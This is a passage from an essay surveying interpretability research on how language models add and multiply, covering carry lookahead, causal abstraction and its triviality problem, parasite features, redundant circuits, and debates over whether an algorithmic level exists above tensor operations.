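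The method is exact until a run of columns that each sum to 9 extends beyond the columns it checks. In 45 + 55, the column to the right of the hundreds digit sums to 9 and the next sums to 10, so the rule correctly writes 1. In 445 + 555, two columns that sum to 9 separate the thousands digit from the column that sums to 10, which is now out of range. The rule writes 0 where the answer, 1,000, needs a 1. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from the mechanism and then found it in the network. The procedure is far more organised than an unordered bag of heuristics, but its fixed reach means it isn't a compact algorithm for addition.

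### Looking one column ahead

General-purpose models may look ahead even less. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that they predict the carry from the next column alone. In 147 + 293, the middle column is 4 + 9 = 13, which guarantees a carry, so the answer must begin with 4. In 147 + 255, the middle column is 4 + 5 = 9, so the answer begins with 4 if the ones column produces a carry and 3 if it doesn't. A model that doesn't use the ones column can't determine which.

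They tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token. Both models wrote the first digit reliably when the middle digits alone determined whether to carry a 1 into it, but did much worse when the middle digits added up to 9. They did poorly even on sums such as 256 + 142, which involve no carrying. A model that only had trouble with carrying would get those right, so this is good evidence for a limited lookahead. While the models were writing the first digit, probes could also identify the ones digit of the answer with only less than 24% accuracy, where chance is 10%.

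The numerical match that Baeumel and colleagues report is less convincing. They reason that 9 is one of 19 possible column sums, so a heuristic that guesses only when the sum is 9 should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and Gemma scored 97.1%. But the 19 sums are not equally likely. A sum of 9 comes up 10% of the time, so the heuristic should score about 95%. Mistral's 94.6% is close to that, while Gemma seems to use some information from the ones column. With one worked example in the prompt, both models scored about 98%.

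Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits per token, had the same trouble at the boundary between tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, the first token of the answer depends on whether 382 + 634 reaches 1,000. The model's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on sums like this one, where the hundreds digits add up to 9. The researchers did not test larger models.

Letting a model write the digits in any order doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Masked diffusion language models can fill in hidden tokens in any order, so they could start with the ones digit. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) examined 751 digits that such models filled in before any digit in the chain of carries leading to them. The models seemed to guess the incoming carry from the digit's own column, which contains no information about it. The predicted digit was correct in all 441 cases where this guess was right and incorrect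 in the other 310.

### A carry as a continuous quantity

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an account with no fixed reach. They studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers, one digit per token. They propose that the model estimates the incoming carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it down. If $r_1, r_2, r_3,\dots$ are the sums of the columns to the right of the current digit, the quantity is

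$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\dots$$

For the first digit of 4,444 + 5,556, this is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + 0.001 = 1, so there is a carry. For 4,444 + 5,555, it is 0.9999, which rounds down to 0, so there is no carry. The formula is exact for numbers of any length, but telling these two sums apart requires a precision of one part in 10,000, and the required precision grows tenfold with each extra digit.

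The model's errors were concentrated where $\Phi$ was close to a whole number and were rarest halfway between. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 to $\Phi$ reproduced this pattern fairly well, explaining 80% of the variance in the error rate. With the same noise, some short sums would turn out as follows:

| Sum | $\Phi$ for the first digit | One-column lookahead | Error rate with noise of 0.05 |
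|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 1.40 | Certain | Almost 0% |
| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | Guess | 34% |
| 140 + 250 | 0.90 | Guess | 2% |
| 150 + 250 | 1.00 | Certain | 50% |

The percentages are only illustrative, because the noise is probably smaller in short sums. The last two rows show how to tell the accounts apart. For a model that looks one column ahead, 150 + 250 should be easy and 140 + 250 hard, and for a model with a noisy estimate it should be the opposite.

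For one group of sums, Wen and colleagues also pushed the final layer's activations towards those typical of a higher or lower carry. This changed the digit, and sums with $\Phi$ near a whole number needed a smaller push. In another test, they worked out each digit from two probes, one for the column sum and one for $\Phi$. The carry was evidently the weaker part, since replacing the probed carry with its true value raised accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, while doing the same for the column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

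Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise seems to use an estimate of size instead of a carried 1. If this account is right, Qwen3-4B has a short general rule and applies it with limited precision. Researchers could easily mistake its errors for those of a model that looks only a column or two ahead.

### One digit or three per token

With three-digit tokens, a carry has to cross fewer token boundaries, but the numbers are harder to line up. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so it splits 4,444 into 444 and 4, and the 444 stands for 4,440. In 444,444, the first 444 stands for 444,000. The model has to work out each token's value from the length of the number.

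Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It still made a few mistakes when it either didn't run code or copied the result wrongly.

Most errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment, the answer begins as if one number had shifted sideways by a few places. In a "close carry" error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together, these account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

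The misalignments depend on the tokenizer. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, the length of a full token. The Gemini models, which appear to read digits one at a time, usually shifted it by one. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that no shorter token was left over.

The close carry errors looked largely independent. If a model fails at each close carry with probability $p$, its chance of getting a sum with $n$ close carries right is $(1-p)^n$. With a 5% failure rate and 15 close carries, a typical number for 75-digit sums, that chance is 46%. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models use error-prone strategies instead of a reliable implementation of addition. But a fairly general column-by-column method that sometimes makes mistakes would probably produce both kinds of error too.

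*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses a stricter test, training models only on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and testing them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. Ordinary transformers struggle with this unless the input includes markers that show which digits belong together. The paper studies looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and can therefore take more steps on a longer sum.

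### Why training fails to find multiplication

In multiplication, each digit of the answer depends on many pairs of digits. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, as $a_0,a_1,\dots$ and $b_0,b_1,\dots$. Column $k$ of the answer collects every product whose positions add up to $k$, plus the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column before:

$$t_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+r_{k-1}.$$

The last digit of $t_k$ goes into the answer and the rest carries over. For 12 × 34, the ones column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. When multiplying two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit of the answer from the right depends on ten products of digits.

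In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers. The model wrote the lowest digit first, so it didn't need to look ahead for carries, but it still got less than 1% of the answers completely right. A 12-layer network did no better. The small network quickly learned the first two digits it wrote and the last, and later the third, but it never learned the four in between.

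Two changes to the training fixed this. In one, the examples at first included written steps, and the researchers removed a few more of them after each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. The same small network then reached 100%. In the other, the examples had no written steps, but the network also had to predict $t_k$ while writing each digit, and it reached 99%.

Bai and colleagues partly worked out the mechanism in the first of these networks. Heads in the first layer each read a pair of digits and store information about their product at earlier positions in the text. Heads in the second layer then collect the pairs used to compute the current digit. The network also represents digits on circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, as larger models do.

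Ordinary training therefore failed because it got stuck on a partial solution, not because the network was too small. Both repairs supplied information about the intermediate steps. The experiments used only four-digit numbers, so they don't show that the successful networks had learned to multiply numbers of any length.

### Writing the steps down

A model that writes out its working can spread the calculation over many forward passes, so a longer number just takes more steps. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) trains a model to multiply this way. For 5,847 × 2, the model should first compute 7 × 2 = 14, write 4 and carry 1. It should then compute 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, 8 × 2 = 16 and 5 × 2 + 1 = 11, which gives 11,694. Each step requires at most multiplying two digits and adding a small carry.

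A model that writes out its steps follows the school algorithm across its text. Within a single pass, it may still get 7 × 2 from a stored answer or a bag of heuristics. The heuristics then only have to cover a small, fixed set of steps. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) makes a similar point about memory, which has to grow with the square of the number of digits if a model multiplies directly but stays roughly constant if it writes the steps.

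Long calculations require very reliable steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect calculation falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that small improvements in accuracy per step therefore greatly extend the length of tasks a model can complete. It attributes failures on longer versions of simple tasks to mistakes in carrying out the steps, and finds that written thinking lets models carry out much longer tasks in one turn.

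The benefit of written steps depends on the operation. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that leading models were excellent at addition with or without extended reasoning. Without it, they were very poor at multiplication and division. They improved on these only by writing between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation, far more than the school method needs.

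Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, measured how writing out the steps affects addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The study compared three versions of the model from successive stages of training, on numbers of two, four and six digits. Writing the steps raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points in the final version, which had been trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers. The two earlier versions had no statistically significant gain. The comparison covers only problems that the model finished both with and without written steps, and the final version often failed to finish six-digit sums.

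All three versions were more accurate when they continued from the final version's working, so the content of the steps mattered. Dalton also blocked the model's attention to chosen parts of its own working. Hiding only the sentence that used a carry did little more damage than hiding a random sentence. Also hiding the sentence before it, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the final version more than hiding a random pair of sentences. This disrupted other digits too, so the lost carry may not fully explain the effect.

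Probes could read the carries from the model's activations, as in Llama, but changing the carries there rarely had the intended effect. In 64 pairs of sums, swapping a learned subspace gave the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in the earliest version and 12.5% in the final one. Copying whole activations never gave the predicted answer. The model may not use the carries that the probes read, or the swaps may have been in the wrong place.

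### Current systems

The failures in this research come mostly from small models answering without written working, and the rest from leading models of 2025. They don't set a limit on current systems, which can write long chains of working, run code, check their results and prove research-level theorems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The proofs confirm a conjecture from the late 1970s that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Writing out such a proof takes a great many forward passes, so the proofs are not evidence of whether any single pass uses heuristics or a compact algorithm.

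## Tests for calling a mechanism an algorithm

A commenter on the 2024 interim study *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* replied that fast parallel computation often looks like a mass of local checks, and gave the example of a circuit that adds binary numbers.

In binary, every digit is 0 or 1. A column with two 1s generates a carry. A column with exactly one 1 passes on a carry if it receives one from the right, and a column with two 0s does neither. (In decimal, the corresponding column sums are 10 or more, exactly 9, and 8 or less.) Number the columns from the right, and write $g_i$ for "column $i$ generates a carry" and $p_i$ for "column $i$ passes one on". The carry out of column $i$ is then

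$$c_i=g_i\ \text{or}\ (p_i\ \text{and}\ c_{i-1}).$$

This is the school rule, which has to wait for the carry from the column before. But one can replace $c_{i-1}$ with its own formula, and go on until no carries are left on the right-hand side. For three columns, this gives

$$c_1=g_1,$$
$$c_2=g_2\ \text{or}\ (p_2\ \text{and}\ g_1),$$
$$c_3=g_3\ \text{or}\ (p_3\ \text{and}\ g_2)\ \text{or}\ (p_3\ \text{and}\ p_2\ \text{and}\ g_1).$$

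A circuit can check these six conditions at the same time. For 3 + 5, or 011 + 101 in binary, column 1 generates a carry and columns 2 and 3 pass it on, so the last condition in each line is true. All three columns send out a carry, and the answer is 1000, or 8.

A 64-column version has 2,080 such conditions, but it needs no more layers than the three-column version if each gate can read any number of inputs, as a neuron can. A researcher who labelled the gates one at a time would get a long list of local rules, such as "active when column 1 has two 1s and columns 2 and 3 have one each". Every label would be right, and no gate would move a 1 from one column to the next. Yet the whole list follows from one rule: for every column $i$ and every column $j$ at or to the right of it, check that $j$ generates a carry and that every column after $j$, up to and including $i$, passes it on.

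### Rules that generate circuits

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so the three-column adder can't add four-column numbers. In circuit complexity, the study of what circuits of a given size and depth can compute, a method for inputs of every length is therefore a family of circuits, one for each length. Unless the family is restricted, its circuits don't need to have anything in common. For example, the $n$th circuit could ignore its input and always output 1 if the $n$th computer program eventually stops, or always output 0 if that program runs forever. This family would "solve" the halting problem, which no program can solve, so no program can generate all of its circuits.

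Theorists exclude such cases by requiring uniformity. A family of circuits is uniform if one fixed program, given $n$, prints the $n$th circuit. The adders are uniform because the sentence that generates them works for any number of columns.

A trained network is only one circuit, and a program can always print one circuit by listing its parts. The useful question for a network is how much shorter a rule that generates the parts can be than the full list. Researchers can get closer to the original test by training the same kind of network on problems of several sizes. The work on modular addition did this, and the same cosine formula described networks with different moduli.

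Othello-GPT gives a mixed result. A single rule of Othello generates all 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, and it would also work on a larger board. No single rule is known to generate the rules the network uses to work out who owns each disc, such as the one for A4. If one does, the network should contain rotated and reflected versions of the A4 rule for the other edges of the board. Researchers could look for these.

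The 10,000-entry table of two-digit sums differs in length in the same way from the school method, which uses a table of 100 digit sums and a rule for carrying. The short description "add the two numbers" covers the large table's answers but not how the table stores them. The two mechanisms also respond differently to damage. Changing one entry in the large table makes one sum wrong, while changing the entry for 6 + 9 in the small table makes 199 of the 10,000 sums wrong, because 100 sums use it for the last digits and 100 use it for the first digits, with 66 + 99 in both groups.

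### What each test can miss

It is easy to shorten a description by leaving things out. The three-step account of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, leaves out the size estimate. The opposite mistake is to conclude that no short description exists because nobody has found one, as someone could after labelling the neurons in a modular addition network one by one.

Another test is whether the model gets the right answer on cases it wasn't trained on. This is simple to check for a network trained on 30% of all possible sums. For a language model, researchers usually don't know which small sums were in the training text. Sums of ten-digit numbers are almost certainly new, but a model can fail on them even if it has a general method. Success also doesn't show which method a model uses, since Clock and Pizza networks both solve new sums but use different methods.

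Errors can be more informative than correct answers, because different methods tend to fail on different inputs. Quirke and Barez, for example, predicted their network's failures from its mechanism. But two accounts can predict the same errors. A model that weighs coarse clues and one that converts units imprecisely would both be expected to make mistakes when comparing similar lengths. If a model makes no mistakes, researchers have to damage it before they can use this test.

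Interventions test the proposed steps directly. An intervention can fail even if the account is right, because other components do the same job or the researcher patched the wrong place. It can also succeed when the account is wrong. This second error is harder to see, and it depends on how the researcher matches the algorithm to the network.

### Matching a program to a network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general mathematical theory. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from the others, and chooses a mapping from the network's states to the values of those variables. The network implements the algorithm if intervening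 on the network and then mapping the result to the algorithm always gives the same result as mapping the intervention first and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

Take the task of judging whether two pairs are alike in being equal or unequal, with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. The program has three variables. $B_1$ is 1 if $x_1=x_2$, $B_2$ is 1 if $x_3=x_4$, and the answer $C$ is 1 if $B_1=B_2$. A small network, adapted from the one in the philosophical paper, starts with four neurons:

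$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),$$
$$h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

With $d_1=h_1+h_2$ and $d_2=h_3+h_4$, its output is

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1-d_2|-0.99\,(d_1+d_2)\big).$$

No neuron in the network stands for "same". The mapping sets $B_1$ to 1 when $h_1=h_2$, $B_2$ to 1 when $h_3=h_4$, and $C$ to 1 when $y=0$. Now run the network on two inputs, then repeat the first run with $h_1$ and $h_2$ copied from the second:

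| Run | Inputs | $h_1,h_2$ | $h_3,h_4$ | $y$ | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First, with $h_1,h_2$ from the second | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program predicts this change because both of its intermediate variables are now 0. Both original runs gave 0, so the swap can't have worked by copying the second run's answer. The program's prediction is correct for every swap of this kind.

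Researchers trained a network on this kind of task. No grouping of its individual neurons matched the program, but they found a match after rotating the vectors. Geiger and colleagues call such a change of coordinates a translation, and their definition depends on which translations one allows.

An intervention can build part of the two-step method that it was supposed to detect. One example is a circuit that computes whether $x_1=x_2$ in one place, $D_1$, and computes the final answer from all four inputs in another, $D_2$. It outputs $D_2$ without using $D_1$, and it has no separate variable for whether $x_3=x_4$. A translation can still define that variable, $B_2$, as "$D_1=D_2$", which always has the right value. But to set $B_1$, the variable for whether $x_1=x_2$, to 0 under this translation, the researcher has to replace the rule for $D_2$ with one that reads only $x_3$ and $x_4$.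 The new rule handles the second pair separately, which the original circuit did not do.

### When almost any algorithm fits

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued against loose definitions of computation. If any mapping from physical states to computational states counts, they said, almost any object implements almost any program. Philosophers call this the triviality problem. A common reply was that the object's causes and effects must match the program's, as well as its sequence of states.

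Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this isn't enough, because with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task matches any neural network that meets five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input. For each possible output, every layer must also have some state that leads to it. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task.

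The second and third conditions suggest why the theorem holds. If a layer's state identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and select a state that makes the network give the same answer. The network then only has to output a result that the mapping has already computed.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They gave Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the models had to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. When the mapping was a neural network with several layers, the swaps matched the algorithm perfectly even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With an eight-layer mapping, the 410-million-parameter model gave a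 nearly perfect match throughout training, although it only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. In a version of the same-or-different task, the researchers also tried an algorithm that stores the first item and then computes the answer in one step. None of their mappings got more than about half the swaps right, apparently because even the most complex ones were too small. Mappings that worked on the name task failed on names that had not appeared in training.

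The simplest restriction is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the Pythia experiments, the success of linear mappings followed the model's own ability much more closely than the success of nonlinear mappings did. But Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction assumes the network stores information linearly, and whether it does is part of what researchers want to find out.

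Two proposals are stricter. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) requires each concept to have its own block of learned coordinates. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the mapping in advance, as a projection onto the activations that a simplified network keeps. Fixing the mapping removes the freedom that causes the problem, but it may miss algorithms whose variables are spread over many neurons, as in the trained same-or-different network.

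Geiger and colleagues instead accept the loose definition of implementation but deny that every implementation explains the system's behaviour. A good explanation should predict what happens with new inputs. For instance, if a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by comparing two relations, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows. By this standard, a mapping that fails on new names explains little, however well it works on the old ones. Feucht and colleagues met a demanding version of this standard with their patches between plain sums and questions about months.

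### A carry that the model hardly uses

Linear mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a carried 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right. For 27 + 64, the ones column produces a carry and the answer is 91. If the model represents the carry, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81.

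The researchers didn't reliably find such a variable with a rotation alone. When they also allowed a linear transformation of two of the rotated coordinates, they found one that worked well in several layers. But removing those two dimensions at the layer where the swaps worked best still left accuracy at 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after removing two random dimensions. The successful swaps therefore weren't enough to show that the model carries digits much as schools teach.

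A made-up example shows how a swap can control an answer through a variable that the model doesn't use. Suppose a state has two coordinates, $u$ and $v$. Sums with a carry have $u=1$ and others have $u=-1$, but no later layer reads $u$. All sums have $v=0$. If $v$ were 1, later layers would raise the tens digit by one, and if it were −1, they would lower it by one. Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

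$$s=\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2},\qquad t=\frac{u-v}{\sqrt2}.$$

A sum with a carry is at $(1,0)$, and a sum without one is at $(-1,0)$. Replacing only the first sum's $s$ with the second's and rotating back gives $(0,-1)$, so the tens digit falls by one. The opposite swap gives $(0,1)$, so the tens digit rises by one. Swapping $s$ between two sums that both have a carry, or both lack one, changes nothing. The swap itself connected the two coordinates, so every result agrees with the carry rule even though the model never used $u$ to set the tens digit.

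The researchers call such a variable a parasite feature. They also successfully trained the mapping to use the same information about carries to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do. In another test, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether a small model preferred "is" or "are", although gender doesn't affect that choice in English.

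The ablation is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't use these dimensions, because other parts of a model can sometimes make up for a missing component. It also doesn't rule out a carry elsewhere in the model. Tests should combine swaps with removal. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in the same model do better on removal, since the model gets far fewer plain sums right without them.

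### Readable but unused

Probes have a simpler form of the same weakness. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models predict sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves randomly between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The best way to predict the next symbol is to keep a running belief, which is a probability for each hidden state.

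The researchers tested 12 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 such processes. Predictions generally approached the best possible as the sequences got longer, but no known algorithm matched the models in every setting. In Qwen-3-1.7B, on a process that changes state slowly and emits unreliable symbols, probes could already read the belief well in layers 0 to 2. Patching those layers didn't change the prediction as expected, even when the researchers replaced the whole vector, so later layers evidently got the information elsewhere, perhaps from earlier positions in the text. Patching deeper in the network did change the prediction as expected.

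In OLMo-2-1B, probes could also read the belief, but patching failed entirely. Replacing the whole vector in the last layer produces the other run's prediction, so a failure even there would mean that the model's predictions don't follow the belief at all. This fits the model's poor performance on the task.

Qwen's method also depended on the process. Probes could always decode a prediction based only on the latest symbol. Patching that prediction had almost no effect in the slow, noisy process, but it worked nearly as well as patching the full belief when the latest symbol nearly determined the hidden state. The best single account was a predictor that learns weights for the last few symbols. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models use approximations over a limited window, even where a longer window would predict better. A test on only one kind of process could easily have identified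 a different algorithm.

### Several circuits for one task

A successful circuit may also be one of many. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could do the task with two names when all other connections were set to zero. A second search added a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, about 4% of the total each, and both got every answer right. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit, which is about twice what two random selections of the same sizes would share.

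Twenty searches with such a penalty had 11 of 7,382 connections in common. Even without the penalty, twenty searches from different random starts shared only 20 of 6,560. The results were similar for the other tasks tested, so a circuit that passes the usual tests need not be the only one.

A circuit with only three connections got 86.7% of the answers right. In the intact model, removing any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. A researcher who tested these connections one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

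The number of circuits that pass depends partly on how much of the model's output they have to reproduce. An answer counted as correct if the right name had a higher probability than the other name. With another search method, the lowest overlap between circuits was 6.4% when they only had to make this choice correctly, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

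Two circuits can also carry out the same steps with different components, as modular addition networks with different frequencies do. The finding is therefore a stronger objection to calling a set of components "the circuit" than to saying that a model uses a certain algorithm. But a model can also use different mechanisms for different prompts within a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for three-operand prompts also handled two-operand prompts, while the circuit for two-operand prompts handled only those. Averaging over all the prompts would have mixed the two circuits. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that such overlap is normal in language models. It suggests asking whether sound mechanisms control the output, rather than looking for one place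 where the understanding is.

### The cases compared

In each case below, many units contribute part of the result. Researchers have not shown that any of the mechanisms for ordinary addition works through the columns from right to left within a single forward pass. The cases differ mainly in whether researchers have found a short rule that connects the units, and in how many of the tests they applied.

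Only the modular addition networks pass all four tests. They are also small, with known training data and few enough inputs to test every one. Most of the gaps are in the rows for language models trained on ordinary text. The descriptions for Llama 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B differ partly because one team labelled neurons separately while the other looked for circles that connect them, so "none found" does not mean that none exists.

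| Case | Short description | Correct beyond training cases | Predicts errors | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in Llama 3 8B | None found, only labels for thousands of neurons | Not tested | Weakly | Removing a heuristic does most harm to sums that fit it |
| Two-digit sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Three steps, with the size estimate unexplained | Not tested | No errors to predict | Suppressing one pathway leaves the other mostly intact |
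| Comparing units in Qwen3-4B-Base | Two clues | Often wrong on close pairs | Yes, for most kinds of unit | Most swaps match, but they would also match an exact rule |
| Who owns each disc in Othello-GPT | None found | Yes, on new games | Not tested | Editing the board changes the predicted moves |
| Legal moves in Othello-GPT | One rule for all patterns | Yes, on new games | Not tested | Removing a pattern's neurons works in some positions |
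| Small modular addition networks | One formula | Yes | Yes, when only one circle is left | Removing any main frequency does harm, and removing the rest helps |
| Number helix in GPT-J | Nine quantities, with the adding step unconfirmed | Not tested | Only partly | The fitted helix has most of the real vector's effect |
| Sums and months in Llama-3.1-8B | Six circles, with large numbers unexplained | Not tested | Yes, after removing the period-2 neurons | Most swaps match, and some work between tasks |
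| One-layer addition transformer | A check of three neighbouring columns | Fails on long runs of 9s | Yes, in advance | Replacing a head's output has the expected effect |
| Ten-digit sums in Qwen3-4B | One formula for the carry | Less reliable near whole numbers | Yes | Pushing the activations changes the digit |
| Carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B | The school's carry rule | Not tested | Not tested | Swaps match, but removal does almost no harm |
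| Hidden Markov models in Qwen-3-1.7B | None fits every setting | Yes, on new sequences | Not tested | Fail in the first layers of one setting and work later |

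## Whether there is an algorithmic level above the tensor operations

Researchers can accept all of these results and still disagree about how to interpret them. One view is that any short description of a language model only approximates what its weights do, so no algorithm exists above the tensor operations. Another is that the heuristics together form a messy algorithm. A third possibility is that the model runs a compact algorithm that researchers miss because they label one neuron at a time.

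### What the forward pass leaves unexplained

A language model's forward pass is a finite list of multiplications, additions and simple functions in a fixed order. A person could carry it out by hand given enough time, so it is an algorithm by any ordinary definition. Anyone who denies that a language model has an algorithm must therefore mean something else by the word.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a record of this whole calculation for one input the "straightforward explanation". If a network $f$ turns the input $x$ into the output $y$, the record is a proof that $f(x)=y$. Such a record exists for every network and input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place it at Marr's implementation level and consider it usually a poor explanation because it is long and not very illuminating.

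For "226−68=" in Llama 3 8B, the record would contain roughly 30 billion multiplications. Nothing in it marks which numbers represent 226, or which ones represent a result between 150 and 180. It is also no help with "226−67=", which needs a new record. The weights cover both prompts, but there are about 8 billion of them, while a table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300 needs only 90,601 entries. (The weights also do everything else the model can do.)

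The record of a model's tensor operations is equally exact whether its answer is right or wrong. Queloz and Beckmann make a similar point against describing language models only in mathematical or statistical terms. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a model needs to know whether it depends on how symptoms relate to diseases or only on which words tend to occur together. Both methods consist of matrix multiplications, so to tell them apart she has to ask what the model's internal states represent.

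Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information, and planting the information where it doesn't belong must make the model err in a predictable way. Two results on addition show how the conditions work:

| Condition | Lookup feature for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B |
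|---|---|---|
| Information | Active when the last digits are 6 and 9 | Differs between sums with and without a carry |
| Use | Suppressing it loses the last digit | Removing it leaves accuracy at 98.8% |
| Predictable error | Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 turns 1995 into 1998 | Swapping it usually changes the answer as predicted |

The carry variable fails the condition about use, so by this standard Llama doesn't represent a carry there, even though the swaps worked. By the same standard, Haiku does represent the pair of last digits. A complete record of each model's forward pass would not reveal this difference.

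### Descriptions that only approximate the weights

The best argument against an algorithmic level is that every description shorter than the tensor operations themselves leaves out something that affects the output. The argument dates back to a 1980s dispute about connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland proposed that the brain stores a memory as a pattern over many units. The psychologist Donald Broadbent thought this was probably true but irrelevant to psychology, because it concerned only the physical implementation and psychological theories belonged at Marr's computational level. Rumelhart and McClelland replied in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985) that he had skipped the algorithmic level, where they placed their model.

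Their example was sorting. Two programs can put any list in the same order but take very different amounts of time. For a list of 1,000 items, a simple method that inserts each item into its place needs about 250,000 comparisons on average, while one that repeatedly merges sorted lists needs about 10,000. The two methods are the same at the computational level, but psychologists measure speed, difficulty and the effects of noise or damage, which depend on the algorithm.

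Other critics had suggested that a connectionist network was just a detailed version of some tidier theory, much as assembly code can be a detailed version of a program in Pascal, a more readable language. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that the Pascal and assembly versions match exactly only when a compiler has translated one into the other. A programmer working directly in assembly code can write programs that no Pascal program would compile to. The same reply applies to language models, since training adjusts the weights directly and no compiler translates a readable program into them.

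Rumelhart and McClelland therefore expected tidier theories to be approximations. One such theory gave every word its own detector, called a logogen, and researchers had to decide whether a word had one logogen or three. In a distributed network, a word could have the equivalent of two and a half. They compared the tidier theories to Newtonian mechanics and the distributed ones to quantum field theory. Newton's laws are simpler and work well over a wide range, and physicists know where those laws break down.

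Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, made the claim more precise. He held that a "complete, formal, and precise" account of intuitive thinking is generally possible only at the level of the units, and that a description using everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or inexact. For instance, one network that formed the past tense of English verbs represented "go" as a large pattern over units for fine details of sound, such as a rounded sound between a front vowel and a back one.

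Smolensky made an exception for people who consciously follow rules. He expected a description in terms of concepts to match their thinking closely. A language model that writes out its working is roughly similar, because its text may follow the school method exactly even if no single forward pass does.

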